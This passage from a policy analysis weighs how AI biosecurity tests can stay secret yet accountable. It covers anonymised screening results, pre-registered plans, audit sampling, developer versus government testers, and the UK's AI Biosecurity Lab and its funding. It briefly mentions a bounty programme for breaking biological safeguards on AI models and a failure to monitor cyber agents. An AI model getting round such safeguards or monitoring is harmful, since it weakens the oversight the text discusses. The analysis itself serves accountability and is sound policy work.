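Withholding the details of a test makes misuse harder, but outsiders then have to trust the people who ran it. In the follow-up study of DNA screening, the four tools' scores on short pieces of DNA ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 means every verdict was right and 0 is no better than chance. Wittmann and colleagues identify the makers only by number, so even a well-meaning DNA supplier cannot tell from the study which tool scored 0.8.

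Numbering the tools instead of naming them has a decent justification, since naming the weakest one could show an attacker which suppliers to try. It also spares the weakest tool's maker embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. The researchers could have reduced the problem by telling suppliers the names privately, and perhaps they did.

The evidence a critic needs depends on which part of a defensive claim they doubt. A critic who doubts the purpose needs to see the decision or countermeasure that followed the research. One who worries about leaks needs to know who holds the material, but not what it contains. Only a critic who doubts the result itself needs the questions, answers and methods, and a few vetted specialists can examine those on everyone else's behalf.

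Some secrecy is excessive by this standard. The company whose model alarmed David Relman could have named itself and described its new safeguards in general terms, which would have helped an attacker very little.

An organisation can also make a secret test harder to manipulate by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its plan beforehand. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the plan's contents but would change if anyone altered them. An auditor with access to the plan can later confirm that nobody moved the threshold after seeing the results. This wouldn't show that the plan was good, so the auditor would also need to understand the subject.

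Auditors can check a random sample of projects instead of reading everything. Suppose an agency has 100 secret projects and five of them break the rules. An auditor who picks 20 at random has about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. If only one project breaks the rules, the chance falls to 20 percent. But the calculation assumes a complete list of projects, which even the White House reportedly lacked in the case of Bacchus. Auditors therefore need to see budgets and purchasing records too.

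### Developer, contractor or government body

A developer's own staff can test a model most thoroughly, because they can remove its safeguards, study how it reached an answer and change it the same day. But they work for the company that would lose money if a bad result delayed a release. Without outside testers, people outside the company might never learn of a serious mistake, such as OpenAI's failure to monitor its cyber agents in July 2026.

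A paid contractor can bring specialist skills and compare models from several developers. However, it depends on those developers for income as well as access, and may lose customers if it repeatedly reports bad news. A single contractor can also spread one error across the industry, as happened with Irregular's test scenario.

OpenAI runs a bounty programme that, according to Hindustan Times, pays $50,000 and invites vetted applicants to break its biological safeguards. Bounty hunters are paid for finding problems, which gives them a much better incentive than contractors have. OpenAI still decides whom to admit, and the programme tests the safeguards rather than what the model could do without them.

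Government bodies don't need to sell anything. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a 2026 job advertisement, offers applicants access to several developers' models before release and the freedom to work "without product pressure". The team intends its findings to inform decisions by governments and developers, and it also studies whether safeguards on specialised biological models work.

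A government tester may not reassure everyone. According to the same advertisement, staff must pass a high level of security vetting, which normally requires about ten years of residence in Britain, and the team plans to work more closely with the security services. Cleared staff can learn from intelligence about real attackers, so their tests may be more relevant. But a foreign government would see cleared staff studying in private how AI could help with chemical and biological misuse.

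AISI also can't force companies to act, and its own runaway cyber tests showed that a public body can be careless too. Even so, a government body seems the best choice for the most hazardous biology tests, mainly because its income doesn't depend on pleasing the company. Developers would still have to test continuously, since they change their models far more often than an outside body could examine them.

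### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. In *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the Cabinet Office says the lab's first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. These are among the safer kinds of biodefence work, and an attacker would gain little from most of the results.

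According to Hindustan Times, the lab would use AI for medicine and also make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The Cabinet Office makes a weaker claim about the second task. It says the lab's research will strengthen resilience to biological risks, "including those enabled by advances in AI", but does not list testing AI models for misuse, which AISI already does, among the lab's first tasks.

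The difference matters because a misuse test requires asking a model for help with an attack, which a lab can avoid when building a disease detector. The lab's wider mission is to help Britain "understand, prevent, detect and respond to" biological threats. "Understand" could cover the kind of threat assessment that caused the dispute over NBACC, whose broad mission became alarming once an official listed what it might include. The British government could avoid a similar dispute by stating early which kinds of threat research the lab will not do.

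The government is providing £100 million for the lab and the companies up to £200 million, though Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies' share is not cash. OpenAI's £100 million consists of computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind programme. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that the government is spending another £65 million on surveillance and countermeasures, for a total of £165 million in public money.

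Up to two-thirds of the lab's announced £300 million is in the companies' own products and services. Credits can't pay for a technician or a freezer, and they probably cost the companies less to provide than their face value. They are still useful to a lab that plans to run a lot of AI models, but scientists with free credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have less reason to look for a better tool elsewhere.

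This dependence would be a much bigger problem if the lab evaluated the models of the companies that provide most of its resources. That is a good argument for leaving the evaluations to AISI, which, according to Reid, received a further £120 million in the same package (his published article prints pounds as euros). Reid also quotes Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, welcoming the lab on behalf of Anthropic. Clifford's move to Anthropic is a reason to publish the terms on which the companies are contributing, though it doesn't show that anyone acted improperly.

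The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. Its partners in the wider initiative include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the military research agency now at Porton Down, so some of the lab's work may be secret. The Cabinet Office has promised a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities, with details to follow. Those details should include whether the committee can see and stop secret projects, and whether companies that supply the lab can sit on it.
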